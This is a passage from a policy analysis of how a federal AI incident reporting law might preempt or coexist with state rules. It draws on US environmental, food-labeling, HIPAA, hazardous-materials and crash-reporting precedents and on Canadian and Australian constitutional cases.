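A state AI law that borrows federal definitions should therefore specify which version applies. California's SB 53 provides a different protection by requiring the state to withdraw recognition from a federal rule that becomes too weak.

Some states responded by expanding their programs. New York adopted a mandatory reporting program in December 2025, partly to preserve information that the federal government might stop collecting, but it will not enforce the first deadline until the end of 2027. Washington removed its reporting threshold for electric power companies, beginning with 2027 emissions. Colorado had relied on EPA's electronic system and created its own workbooks and form for companies when that system was not ready.

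These programs would only partly replace the federal one. A state generally cannot demand reports from a company without a sufficient connection to it, so a power plant in a state with no reporting law may disclose nothing if the federal program ends. Losing a federal AI reporting duty would leave a smaller gap as long as at least one large state kept its own law, because developers based elsewhere would still have to follow it.

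State programs also count emissions differently. California and the federal program convert other gases into carbon dioxide by comparing their warming effect over 100 years, while New York uses 20 years. Methane warms the climate strongly but does not last long, so a ton of it counts as roughly 28 tons of carbon dioxide over 100 years and roughly 84 over 20. A plant that leaks 100 tons of methane would report about 2,800 tons to the federal program and 8,400 to New York. Both figures come from the same measurement, so the extra arithmetic should take little work, but anyone comparing the two reports could easily be misled. Governments could avoid this by collecting the amount of each gas and doing the conversion themselves.

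An oil industry group has argued in court that the Clean Air Act preempts New York's program, and the parties have paused the case until April 2027. The Act has no savings clause that protects state emissions reporting as clearly as the one in the 1986 toxics law. Even if New York wins, it will have spent money defending an authority that Congress could have confirmed by adding one sentence to the Act.

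The toxics inventory has been more secure because Congress wrote its main duties into a statute. EPA must notify Congress and wait at least a year before it begins a rulemaking to reduce how often companies report. In 2006, the agency allowed more plants to file a short form that omitted the quantities they had released, and Congress reversed the change in 2009. Congress has also ordered EPA to keep adding PFAS to the inventory. It covered 206 of them by February 2026, according to EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* (2026). So the administration that proposed ending most greenhouse gas reporting was also expanding the toxics inventory. An AI reporting floor would last longer if Congress specified the duties itself instead of authorizing an agency to create them.

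### Why the 2016 chemicals law spares state reporting

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets EPA require tests of industrial chemicals and restrict dangerous ones. Congress's 2016 reform of the act gave federal decisions more power to displace state restrictions. Once EPA restricts a chemical, or finds that it poses no unreasonable risk, states generally may not impose new restrictions for the uses and dangers EPA considered. The law makes exceptions for older state laws and lets states apply for waivers. It also preserves actions under state statutes in effect on August 31, 2003, which protects the Massachusetts act.

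Congress still lets states require companies to monitor a chemical, report on it or provide other information about it if federal law does not already require them to. Suppose EPA finds that a solvent in paint remover poses no unreasonable risk. A state could no longer ban the product because of the risks EPA had considered, but it could require manufacturers to disclose which of their products contain the solvent and how much.

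Treating state reporting requirements differently from state bans makes sense if the aim is to protect a national market. Unlike a ban, a reporting requirement does not force a manufacturer to change its product, and the reported information may help EPA or other states decide whether a restriction is necessary.

The law still treats duplication as a burden. A state may not require a company to develop information, such as laboratory test results, that is reasonably likely to duplicate information EPA has already ordered. Nor may it require notice of a new use of a chemical when EPA has already required that notice. The exception for state reporting likewise protects only duties that federal law does not impose, though a duplicate report outside the exception is not necessarily preempted. Congress was evidently more willing to tolerate additional reports than duplicate ones. This was a political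 judgment, since the statute contains no measurement of the burden of either.

Under a similar rule for AI, a state could require developers to report near misses that federal law did not cover. It might not be able to demand a separate report of an incident they had already described to a federal office. The case is harder if the state wants the same facts within 72 hours and the federal deadline is 15 days, because officials might need them during the 12 days in between. Congress could avoid this dispute by requiring developers to send one report to both governments by the earlier deadline.

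Federal delays create another difficulty. Under the chemicals law, EPA has ordered manufacturers to report on PFAS they have made since 2011, but it has repeatedly postponed the start. As of mid-2026, reporting was to begin no later than January 31, 2027, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). Minnesota passed its own law in 2023 requiring companies to report PFAS they intentionally add to products. The two requirements differ enough that the state duty should count as additional. If they had been identical, a company could have argued that federal law already required the information, even though EPA had not yet collected any. An AI law that displaces duplicate state reports should do so only once developers have begun filing the federal ones.

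## How have other federal disclosure laws handled stricter state rules?

Federal pollution reporting laws mostly let states require more, but Congress has often given states less freedom over other kinds of disclosure. States can't go beyond federal requirements for food labels, though they can for medical privacy. They can require a phone call about a chemical spill but not a written report of their own. Several of these laws had to settle who decides whether a state rule is stricter than the federal one, a question that a federal AI reporting floor would also raise.

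### One nutrition label, enforced by the states

By the late 1980s, large companies were selling packaged food nationwide, and many states were considering labeling bills. Food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt state labeling rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that the George H.W. Bush administration at first doubted the need for preemption, while state leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 set a single label for manufacturers and let states enforce it.

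The preemption clause in the U.S. Code (2023) bars states from requiring nutrition labeling that is "not identical" to the federal kind. A state could not require a line for a vitamin that the federal label omits, even though a manufacturer could easily print it. But a state may sue in its own name over food within its borders that breaks the federal rules, once it has given the federal government 30 days' notice. The U.S. Code grants this right directly, so it does not depend on agency regulations, as the states' role in the July FRONTIER Act does.

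Congress required uniformity for ordinary consumer information but exempted food safety warnings from the ceiling. An AI ceiling with the same exception would displace little, because the frontier reporting laws are entirely about safety. A state can also petition for an exemption if its rule meets a particular need for information that the federal rules do not meet, is compatible with federal law and does not unduly burden interstate commerce.

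Congress also let state nutrition labeling rules stand until the federal regulations took effect. For six older labeling provisions, it first ordered a study of whether the federal rules were good enough to replace the state ones. The Institute of Medicine reported in 1992 that most were, but it found the federal rules on deceptive packaging inadequate and suggested keeping state rules on the subject until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had an adequate policy. The statute also kept FDA from delaying preemption indefinitely by making the agency's proposals final automatically if it missed its deadlines.

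### Vermont's label and the weaker federal one

Congress preempted state labels for genetically modified food before the federal rules were in place. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required such labels from July 1, 2016. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *New Bioengineered aka GM Food Disclosure Law* (2021), food companies had to begin relabeling all their food because they do not make products for just one state. On July 29, 2016, President Obama signed a law that barred such state requirements and required the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to write a national rule.

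Vermont had the only such law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states passed similar ones. About half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending.

The federal replacement was much weaker. According to the Senate Agriculture Committee's *A National Bioengineering Labeling Disclosure Standard* (2016), USDA could audit a company's records and publish a summary, but it could not fine the company or recall its food. Instead of printing a statement or symbol, manufacturers could use a digital link that shoppers had to scan. Restaurants did not have to disclose anything, and states could not require them to. Companies had to disclose only "bioengineered" food, but states could not require labels for "genetically engineered" food, a term Congress deliberately chose because it was broader.

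Preemption began immediately, but companies did not have to comply with the federal rule until January 1, 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard*. For almost five and a half years, no American government required the label. The federal rule also excluded refined products, such as oil and sugar from modified crops, if they no longer contained detectable modified DNA. The FDA had warned that the bill's definition would exclude many such foods, according to JD Supra.

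On October 31, 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that USDA had wrongly treated undetectable material as absent, and that the lower court should have struck down the options to disclose by digital link or text message. Patel and Luo explain in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* that USDA may still set a minimum amount below which companies need not disclose. The scope of the federal duty to disclose was therefore still unsettled nine years after Congress displaced Vermont's law.

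A legislator could reasonably have wanted a weaker rule than Vermont's. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no extra risk, and many thought that prominent labels would confuse shoppers. There is no similar consensus that frontier AI is safe. The five-and-a-half-year gap is a problem whatever the merits of the label, and Congress could easily have avoided it by following its own example from 1990.

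### When Congress usually preempts

Fu and Phillips-Robins use both food laws in a history of how Congress has treated new technologies over the past century. They find that it has generally preempted state law for one of three reasons:

- to stop conflicting state laws from fragmenting a national industry, as with nutrition labels;
- to stop an outlier state from imposing its preferences on the rest of the country, as with Vermont;
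- to make use of federal expertise, as with nuclear power.

Congress has rarely preempted state laws without replacing them with a federal rule, and it has rarely taken over a whole policy area. Writing the federal rule often helps legislators see which state powers they need to displace. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time to preempt is after conflicting laws start to multiply but before states become attached to them.

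The first reason is weak for frontier reporting because the laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar. The second requires more than an unusual rule in one state. Fu and Phillips-Robins say the rule must also be substantively flawed and have a real prospect of becoming the national standard in practice. SB 53 may have become something like a national standard, but New York and Illinois chose to build on it. If California gave its officials the power to shut down a model, as its expert panel recommended, that power would be a better candidate for preemption because a shutdown could affect users everywhere.

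Expertise is the strongest reason for a federal role in AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins expect federal agencies to find it much easier than states to hire people who can evaluate advanced models. But a federal office could use that expertise without displacing state law. Relying on one regulator also has risks. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse both the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of slowing innovation far more than safety requires. In September 2025, they considered transparency a natural place for federal AI law to start, though they thought state experiments might be valuable in the near term.

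### HIPAA keeps "more stringent" state laws

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to national privacy rules that set a floor for protecting the medical records held by hospitals, insurers and others. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preemption of State Law*, these rules preempt a state law only if it is "contrary" to them, by much the same test that courts use for conflict preemption. Even a contrary state law still applies if it concerns the privacy of health information and is "more stringent" than the federal rules.

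The regulation defines "more stringent" by six criteria, and a state law has to meet only one of them. It can:

- restrict a use or disclosure that federal law would permit;
- give patients greater rights to see or correct their records;
- require that patients receive more information;
- make the rules on patients' permission more protective, for example by narrowing what it covers;
- require more detailed records or reports, or make organizations keep them longer;
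- give patients greater privacy protection in any other way.

A state law is more stringent than federal law if it gives patients a right to copies of their records sooner, according to *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent"*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services.

HHS does not rule on whether a state law is more stringent than the federal privacy rules. It explains in an archived answer that more stringent laws are already exempt from preemption, so nobody needs its permission to follow them. Anyone, including a governor, may ask HHS to exempt a contrary state law for certain other reasons, such as preventing health care fraud or meeting a compelling public health need. In practice, a hospital's lawyers first judge whether a state law is more stringent, and if somebody sues, a court makes the final decision.

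This works partly because there should rarely be a need to decide whether the state or federal law is stricter. HHS says it is unusual for a state law to be both contrary to the federal rule and more stringent. When a hospital can obey both laws, it must, and the state law stays in force even if it is weaker. Trahan's November floor would require many more comparisons because it would displace weaker state laws even when developers could comply with both.

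HIPAA's rules also preserve state laws on reporting disease, injury, child abuse, births and deaths, whether or not those laws are more stringent than the federal rules. Congress could protect state laws requiring AI incident reports in the same way.

### Hazardous materials need matching written reports

Federal law on transporting hazardous materials comes close to setting a ceiling on state rules. On five subjects, including written reports of accidental releases, the U.S. Code preempts any state rule that is not "substantively the same" as the federal one. States may make only slight changes to the wording. When Congress strengthened the clause in 1990, it found that differing state rules confused shippers and carriers and could create hazards in other states.

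A leaking railroad tank car in New Orleans led to a dispute over these limits. Louisiana required everyone involved in a serious accident to telephone the state immediately and then send a written report. State police cited ATOFINA, which had made the chemical in the car, for failing to call. ATOFINA asked the federal government to declare Louisiana's requirements preempted, and the Department of Transportation ruled on the request in *Louisiana Requirements for Hazardous Materials Incident Notification* (2004).

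The department let Louisiana keep its phone call requirement because emergency response is a local job and Congress had deliberately left oral notice out of the preemption clause. But it held that federal law preempted the state's written report requirement. Louisiana could not even make carriers send it copies of reports they had already filed with the federal government, which the department considered redundant because states could get the information from the department itself.

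Anyone directly affected by a state rule can ask the department for a ruling or go to court. The department must decide within 180 days or publish its reasons for taking longer. It invited comments on ATOFINA's application in October 2000 but did not rule until November 2004. A state can also request a waiver if its rule protects the public at least as well as the federal one and does not unreasonably burden commerce. In 2012, Congress extended the clause to more kinds of written incident reports, so states now have less freedom than Louisiana had.

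If an AI law followed this model, the states' 24-hour emergency warnings would be more likely to survive preemption than their 72-hour reports, at least if developers gave the warnings by phone. But the department's reasoning does not fully fit AI. It assumed that written reports contain nothing urgent because responders have already dealt with the spill by the time the reports arrive. A thief can keep using a stolen model for months, so a written report three days after the theft could still help a state protect people.

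### Breach notices and crash reports

By 2018, every state had a law requiring companies to notify people of breaches of their personal data, although Congress had passed no general law of this kind. California's law, the first, took effect in 2003. A company that loses customers' personal data must usually follow the law of each state where the affected people live.

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated that state data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Because states had adopted their laws at different times, they could use complaints to the Federal Trade Commission to compare rates of identity theft before and after adoption.

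That is a modest benefit, and it is hard to measure because victims often do not know how a thief got their data. The true benefit may be larger than the study found, since a company that improves its security because of California's law also protects customers in states without one, which makes the two groups of states look more alike. The result is still some of the better evidence that state disclosure laws can reduce harm, but we cannot tell from it whether fifty such laws work better than one national law would.

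Companies that operate automated vehicles report crashes to both federal and state regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives them five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, involves a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, or sets off an air bag. It requires monthly reports of other crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems.

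As of January 2025, California's rule (California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Collisions*) gave companies 10 days to report any collision during testing that damaged property or hurt someone. California would probably get the first report if a test car scraped a parked van, while the federal agency would get it if the car put a cyclist in the hospital. Neither rule is stricter overall, but nobody has to rank them because the company files both reports.

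The federal government has since lengthened its deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, which was one day until June 2025, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. California, by contrast, expanded its collision reporting in April 2026 and began to require data on system failures, hard braking and miles traveled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A state with its own reporting system can keep collecting information when federal officials give companies more time to report.

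Some of the overlap is within a single state. Inside Global Tech notes that robotaxi companies in California must also meet separate requirements from the state's utilities commission. California could combine the two systems without Congress.

### When the state rule is faster but narrower

An AI floor could produce a harder comparison than any of these, because a state rule could set a shorter deadline than the federal one but cover fewer incidents. For example, federal law might require developers to report every theft of a model's weights within 15 days, while a state requires a written report within 72 hours, but only if the theft leads to an injury.

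The preemption rule matters only when somebody gets hurt, because otherwise the federal duty is the only one that applies, and the developer has 15 days to report. The table shows the likely result if Congress copied each model for AI, with the Commerce Department as the federal agency.

| Model | Who decides | Effect on the state rule | Reports owed after an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | The developer's lawyers, then a court if somebody sues | Survives | State report in 72 hours and federal report in 15 days |
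| Hazardous materials | The Commerce Department, or a court | Federal law preempts it | Federal report in 15 days, plus any immediate phone call the state requires |
| Ordinary conflict preemption | A court | Probably survives | State report in 72 hours and federal report in 15 days |

Under the HIPAA model, a developer can file both reports, so the state rule is probably not contrary to federal law and nobody has to decide which is stricter. If a court did find a conflict, the state rule should still survive despite its narrower coverage, because its deadline is shorter and a state law needs to be more stringent in only one respect. This assumes that Congress adapted HIPAA's six criteria, which concern patients' privacy, to incident reporting.

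The hazardous-materials model would instead preempt the state's written report, because it differs from the federal one in both deadline and coverage, and either difference would be enough. The state could lose 12 days of warning. It could ask for a waiver, but an official would then have to decide whether a faster report about fewer thefts protects the public at least as well as the federal one, and the statute provides no formula for that. The state would have a much better chance of getting the waiver if it first widened its rule to cover every theft.

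Ordinary conflict preemption will usually lead to the same result as HIPAA, but less reliably. If a court decided that the state's 72-hour rule obstructed the purpose of the federal 15-day rule, the state could not invoke an exception for more stringent laws. Butler, the privacy advocate, proposes leaving such disputes to ordinary conflict preemption, which would carry this risk.

Trahan's floor would require courts to compare the state and federal rules. A court that compared the laws as a whole would have to weigh the state's shorter deadline against the federal law's broader coverage. If it instead compared them clause by clause, it might keep the state's deadline but discard its narrower definition. Developers would then have to report every theft within 72 hours, which neither legislature had required.

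Congress could avoid that by leaving every state reporting duty in force unless a developer cannot obey both the state and federal laws, much as the 1986 toxics law does.

### How much does overlap cost?

The best-known estimate of what the federal government would gain if Congress preempted state AI laws comes from CCIA, a technology trade association. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates the gain through 2035 in two parts.

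The smaller part is $39 billion in savings on federal contracts. Wagener expects the government to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He puts the productivity gain of workers who use AI at 15 percent and assumes that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 3 percent, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

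This calculation works only if adoption rises by 20 percentage points, for example from 40 percent of workers to 60 percent. If adoption rose by 20 percent, from 40 to 48 percent of workers, the productivity gain would be 1.2 percent and the saving less than $16 billion. Wagener cites no study showing that preemption would cause either increase. He also assumes that contractors would pass all their savings on to the government.

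The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. He multiplies that by 17.3 percent, the usual ratio of federal revenue to GDP, to get $114 billion in revenue for 2035, and adds smaller amounts for earlier years.

But the Penn Wharton figure is a forecast of AI's effect on the economy, not of preemption's effect. Wagener credits the entire gain to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP through 2035 if state laws remained in force. CCIA itself claims only that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten-year period. If they delayed a tenth, the same method would give about $56 billion. CCIA calls its estimate conservative because Penn Wharton's forecast was the lowest of the four it considered, but a low forecast of AI's effect doesn't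 make the assumption about preemption conservative.

In another calculation, Wagener estimated the total at up to $269 billion, with larger savings on contracts and much smaller tax gains. Because the method can produce such different totals, it is a poor basis for legislation.

Counts of state laws are not much better. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but a law can mention AI without burdening developers. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that many of the 107 AI laws states passed in 2024 banned sexual deepfakes or regulated political advertising, and others only set up study groups or funded research. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's SB 205 would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. That law concerned discrimination, and Colorado replaced it before it took effect.

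USDA's analysis of its food label comes closer to measuring the cost of overlapping disclosure rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that USDA expected annual benefits of $190 million to $565 million, mainly because companies would avoid having to comply with different state labeling rules. It expected the rule to cost between $570 million and $3.9 billion in the first year and no more than $118 million a year after that. On these figures, the savings from a single national label would eventually exceed its cost. But most of the differing state rules were hypothetical, and packaging, unlike an incident report, is expensive to vary by state.

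A rough calculation suggests that duplicate AI reports could cost large developers little. If a developer reported 50 incidents a year to three states instead of one, it would file 100 extra reports. At 20 hours per report and $500 an hour for legal work, these would cost $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. These inputs are invented, and they leave out the risk that three regulators will find inconsistencies among the reports. But the cost would have to be many times higher to seriously burden companies of this size.

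Keith reports that CCIA president Matt Schruers gave an example of contradictory state laws at the December panel. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or keeping the personal information companies would use to do that. Schruers also warned that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. Both concerns are good reasons for Congress to look closely at other state technology laws, but they apply less to the frontier laws.

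### One filing for every government

The most direct way to reduce duplication is a common incident form, like the chemical data sheet in the 1986 toxics law. Developers would file it by the earliest deadline that applies, and a shared system would send it to every office entitled to see it. If a theft injured someone, the developer in the earlier example would file one report within 72 hours, and both governments would receive it.

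There are other ways to reduce duplication, but each takes more away from the states:

- **Federal copies.** As with hazardous materials, developers could report only to a federal office, which would send copies to states that asked. This is the simplest arrangement for companies, but a state would receive only what federal law collected, and only as quickly as the federal office sent it.
- **State enforcement of a federal rule.** This is the nutrition-label model. It puts more officials to work on enforcement, but a state that wanted reports of near misses could not require them.
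- **Substituted compliance.** California, New York and Illinois already provide for this, so it does not need new state laws. But it helps only if the federal rule is close enough to the state's.

A single filing would not suit every emergency. In 2003, the Department of Transportation rejected a trucking industry proposal to let one call notify both local and national authorities of a chemical spill. The Department wanted local authorities to hear immediately and considered separate notice to the federal government essential. AI developers should likewise warn whichever authority can act fastest and complete the form afterward. The shared system would also be an attractive target for hackers because it would hold details of security failures at several developers.

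Even with a single filing, several governments could still penalize the same late report. The hazardous-materials law has a partial solution. Once a state imposes a fine that the department considers appropriate, no other authority may add another. Congress could copy this rule for AI, but it would need a safeguard against token fines. Otherwise, a federal department that disliked AI regulation could approve a small fine from a state friendly to the developer, and so protect the developer from a much larger one elsewhere.

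## How do Canada, Australia and the European Union handle the same question?

Canadian constitutional law comes closest to making spillovers the test for a national minimum. Under one of its powers, the Canadian Parliament can set a minimum standard only if a province's failure to act would seriously harm people elsewhere. Australia's Parliament needs no proof of such harm. It passed an emissions law in 2007 partly to replace several reports with one. The European Union (EU), though not a federation, lets its members exceed its environmental minimums but leaves them little room to add to its AI rules.

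### How Canada decides what is a national concern

Canada's constitution divides lawmaking power between Parliament and the provinces. The provinces control "property and civil rights", which covers most regulation of business. Parliament has a residual power to make laws for the "peace, order, and good government" of the country on matters not assigned to the provinces. Under the national concern doctrine, this power can extend to a problem that once seemed local.

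Canada's modern national concern doctrine comes from *R. v. Crown Zellerbach Canada Ltd* (1988). A logging company had dumped wood waste in Beaver Cove, a body of salt water inside British Columbia. Federal law banned dumping at sea without a permit and counted a province's salt water as sea. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban. It held that a matter of national concern must have a "singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility" that separates it from provincial matters. Marine pollution qualified because it mostly affects places outside any one province and because salt water differs scientifically from fresh water. The boundary between salt and fresh water also kept the federal power within reasonable limits.

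The Court also considered what would happen to people elsewhere if a province failed to regulate its part of the problem. Lawyers call this the provincial inability test. The name is slightly misleading, because the test concerns whether other provinces can protect themselves if the province causing the harm doesn't stop it, even though it may be able to.

The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Yes the federal government can put a price on greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) notes that Canadian courts have rarely found a matter to be of national concern.

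### The carbon price ruling

In 2018, Canada's Parliament set minimum national standards for pricing greenhouse gas emissions, with one charge on fuel and another on large industrial emitters. The federal price was a backstop that applied only where a province's own pricing was too weak. If the federal minimum were $50 a ton, for example, a province that charged $60 would keep its own system, but the federal government could impose its system on a province that charged $30.

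Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta challenged Canada's federal carbon pricing law. In *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021), six of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges upheld it using a three-step test. The federal government must first show that the matter is important enough to the whole country to be worth considering. It must then show that the matter is distinct from provincial ones and that the provinces cannot deal with it. Finally, the court weighs the intrusion on provincial autonomy against the harm that would follow if Parliament could not act.

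The majority also made provincial inability harder to prove than it had been in 1988. The government now has to establish three things:

- **The provinces lack the constitutional power to pass such a law, even together.** They could have agreed on a common carbon price, but any of them could later have withdrawn, and none could have bound the others to a minimum.
- **Leaving out one province would endanger the scheme elsewhere.** Rising emissions in a province with no carbon price could cancel out cuts in the others, and companies might move there to avoid paying.
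- **A province's failure to act would have grave consequences outside it.** Climate change was already causing serious harm across the country, especially in the Arctic, on the coasts and to Indigenous peoples.

The last requirement resembles the economists' spillover test but is much stricter, since a small or moderate spillover will not satisfy it. A serious risk of future harm can be enough, but the Supreme Court of Canada held that inefficiency or extra cost from overlapping laws is "clearly insufficient". CCIA's argument that national AI rules would save money would therefore fail this test, however large the savings.

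Harm outside the province also mattered at the final step. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, the provinces argued that they already had climate policies suited to their own circumstances. The majority accepted that a federal minimum might upset a province's preferred balance between its economy and the environment, but considered this justified because the alternative was irreversible harm across the country and because provinces could still design their own pricing systems.

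A finding of national concern gives Parliament permanent and exclusive power over the matter. The majority defined the matter narrowly, as setting minimum national standards for carbon pricing, so provinces can still regulate the same emissions for their own purposes. Federal law prevails if the two conflict.

### What the dissenting judges feared

Justice Suzanne Côté agreed that Parliament could set a minimum carbon price but thought the act had left that decision to the cabinet. The cabinet could choose which fuels to cover, and some of its regulations could override the act. In March 2025, the cabinet set the consumer fuel charge to zero by regulation, without a vote in Parliament, which supports her description of its power. An AI reporting law that let officials decide which developers had to report would be open to a similar objection.

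Justices Russell Brown and Malcolm Rowe thought the whole act was unconstitutional. Brown argued that the backstop assumed provinces had the power to price carbon, since it applied only where a province had not done so adequately, and that Parliament could not use its residual power to do what the provinces could do themselves. He also thought the matter was divisible, because national emissions are the sum of provincial emissions and each province can regulate its own.

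More broadly, Brown feared that Parliament could take over almost any provincial subject by calling its law a "minimum national standard". Only Parliament can set a national minimum, so describing a law that way practically guarantees that the provinces will seem unable to pass it. He warned of a "supervisory" federalism in which provinces could govern health care or natural resources only in ways that Parliament approved.

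This is a good objection to the first part of the inability test, which almost any national minimum would pass. The majority limits the doctrine by also requiring grave harm outside the province, though this limit depends on judges being willing to enforce it. Parliament could not use the doctrine to set hygiene standards for restaurants, for example, because one province's dirty kitchens do little damage in the next.

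### The 2023 ruling on environmental reviews

Two years later, the Supreme Court of Canada enforced limits on federal environmental law. The Impact Assessment Act of 2019 subjected certain large projects, such as mines, to federal review. In *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* (2023), five of seven judges found most of the scheme unconstitutional, for two reasons. First, federal officials were supposed to be concerned with "effects within federal jurisdiction", but their decisions were not mainly based on those effects. Second, the act defined the effects so broadly that they included matters outside Parliament's power. The Court left in place the separate rules for projects on federal land or outside Canada.

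According to the law firm Blakes, the majority and the dissent agreed that a project's greenhouse gas emissions do not automatically bring it under federal control. The federal power to set a minimum carbon price therefore did not extend to everything that emits carbon. The ruling was advisory, but the federal government accepted it, and Parliament narrowed the act in 2024.

### Could Canada require AI safety reports?

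No Canadian court has applied these tests to AI, so applying them here is an inference from the environmental cases. A federal law that covered only severe incidents involving the most powerful models would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. The harm could easily cross provincial and national borders, and a computing threshold could limit the law's scope much as the line between salt and fresh water did in 1988. A law on AI in general would be much harder to defend, because it would reach hiring, rents, insurance and other matters that provinces already regulate.

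The government could easily show that provinces cannot bind each other to a minimum. It would also have to show that a province's failure to require reports could lead to grave harm elsewhere. A thief might use a stolen model to attack hospitals in another province, and the Court accepts serious risks as well as actual harm. But the government would still need evidence that an earlier report would help prevent the attack. The connection was more direct with carbon, because a province without a carbon price can emit more.

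The federal government would have the most trouble showing that leaving out one province endangers the scheme. Suppose Ontario required incident reports and Alberta did not. An Alberta developer that offered its model in Ontario could still have to report to Ontario, so Alberta's inaction might do little damage. Ontario had no similar way to make Albertans pay for their emissions. Alberta's inaction would matter more if the developer had trained a dangerous model but not released it, because Ontario might then have no basis for demanding a report. The federal government's best argument would therefore concern incidents before release.

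Parliament might instead rely on its power over trade. In 2011, the Supreme Court rejected a national securities law that would have taken over everyday regulation of the industry from the provinces. But it accepted that Parliament could address risks to the whole financial system and collect national data about them. In 2018, it upheld a narrower federal proposal aimed at those risks. These rulings may be a closer precedent for AI reporting than the carbon price, since they concern collecting information about rare events that could harm the whole country.

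If Parliament copied the carbon backstop, AI developers would have to file federal reports only where provincial law was inadequate, whereas an American floor would require them everywhere. A backstop would reduce duplicate filings, but the federal government would not automatically learn of an incident in a province with an adequate law. Parliament could solve this by recognizing a provincial law only if the province promptly forwarded incident reports to the federal government.

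The 2023 ruling suggests another limit. If Parliament justified a reporting law by catastrophic risk, it would be unwise to let federal officials use the reports to order changes to chatbots for purely local reasons, because a court could conclude that the law's main purpose was not to address the cross-border danger.

### Canadian AI law in late 2026

As of early December 2026, Canada has no federal law requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks or report critical incidents. A proposed general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. The AI Governance Tracker notes that the government's 2026 privacy bill, C-36, does not revive it.

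Canada's privacy bill, C-36, would make organizations more open about automated decisions that significantly affect people. A second bill, C-34, would impose duties on social media companies and some chatbot operators, including labeling certain synthetic content. According to Global News' *Is it AI or human?*, neither bill had passed by the end of July, but a ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes had become law in June. Torys' *Legal Landscape Of Artificial Intelligence In Canada* (2026), published in November, still described the privacy bill as a proposal.

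The Canadian government has begun to consider something closer to the American reporting laws. From July 23 to September 23, 2026, it asked the public how to make AI more transparent, including how to track serious incidents (Government of Canada, 2026). The discussion paper's example of an incident was a prompt injection attack, in which someone tricks an AI system into taking unauthorized actions. Such an attack could lead to a data breach or fraud without killing anyone, so a Canadian rule might cover far more than California's. But the government has not committed to legislation, and the law firm Miller Thomson lists voluntary codes, technical standards and procurement rules among the other possible results.

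The legal scholar Michael Geist wants Parliament to go further. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) proposes requiring AI companies to publish their safety policies and their escalation policies, which determine when they alert others to a dangerous user. Geist had raised the issue after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The proposal also covers works used in training data and government demands for user data. Some of the proposal concerns harm within a single province, so Parliament might need to rely on a power other than national concern.

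AI Minister Evan Solomon's public emphasis has changed over the year. In June, he said the government had the tools it needed to address the problems undermining trust in AI, according to The Logic (2026). *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on December 3 he called for a global AI safety board to be set up "very quickly". The board would resemble the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. An international agreement on AI incidents could help Ottawa show that the matter extends beyond the provinces, but it would not settle the question, because signing a treaty gives the Canadian Parliament no new power over provincial subjects.

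The provinces have mostly legislated on narrower matters. Torys describes a Québec law, in force since June 12, 2026, that bans commercial use of a person's identity or image without consent. A Manitoba law on personalized algorithmic pricing took effect on July 1, and Ontario was considering one. None of these laws resembles a frontier reporting law. Saskatchewan and Nova Scotia are preparing laws on data centers. Solomon told a Senate committee in October that Ottawa could not regulate the centers' power use because that was a provincial responsibility, according to Global News' *Ottawa ‘not responsible’ for regulating AI data centre power use*.

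Canada therefore does not yet have a dispute like the American one. Parliament has enacted no reporting rule for frontier AI that could displace provincial rules, and the provinces have enacted few such rules.

### Australia's single emissions report

Under Australia's constitution, the federal Parliament can regulate trading corporations directly, whether or not they cause harm across state lines. A valid federal law also prevails over an inconsistent state law. Parliament therefore had fairly wide discretion when it passed the National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Act in 2007.

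The act's aims included a single national reporting system and an end to duplicate state requirements. A corporate group must report its emissions and energy use each year if it emits at least 50,000 tons of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. It must also report if a single facility emits at least 25,000 tons, and separate thresholds apply to energy. The company reports to a national regulator, which can share the data with the states. The act also provided a way to displace state laws that required the same information.

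In practice, governments seem to have relied more on cooperation than on displacing state law. Under a protocol agreed in 2009, states were to use the national data where possible instead of collecting their own. Some state requirements remained, such as a Victorian program, begun in 2008, that made large users of energy and water plan savings and report on their progress. It is unclear how much duplication the 2007 act removed, so the act is better evidence that a shared report is workable than that displacing state law saves much money.

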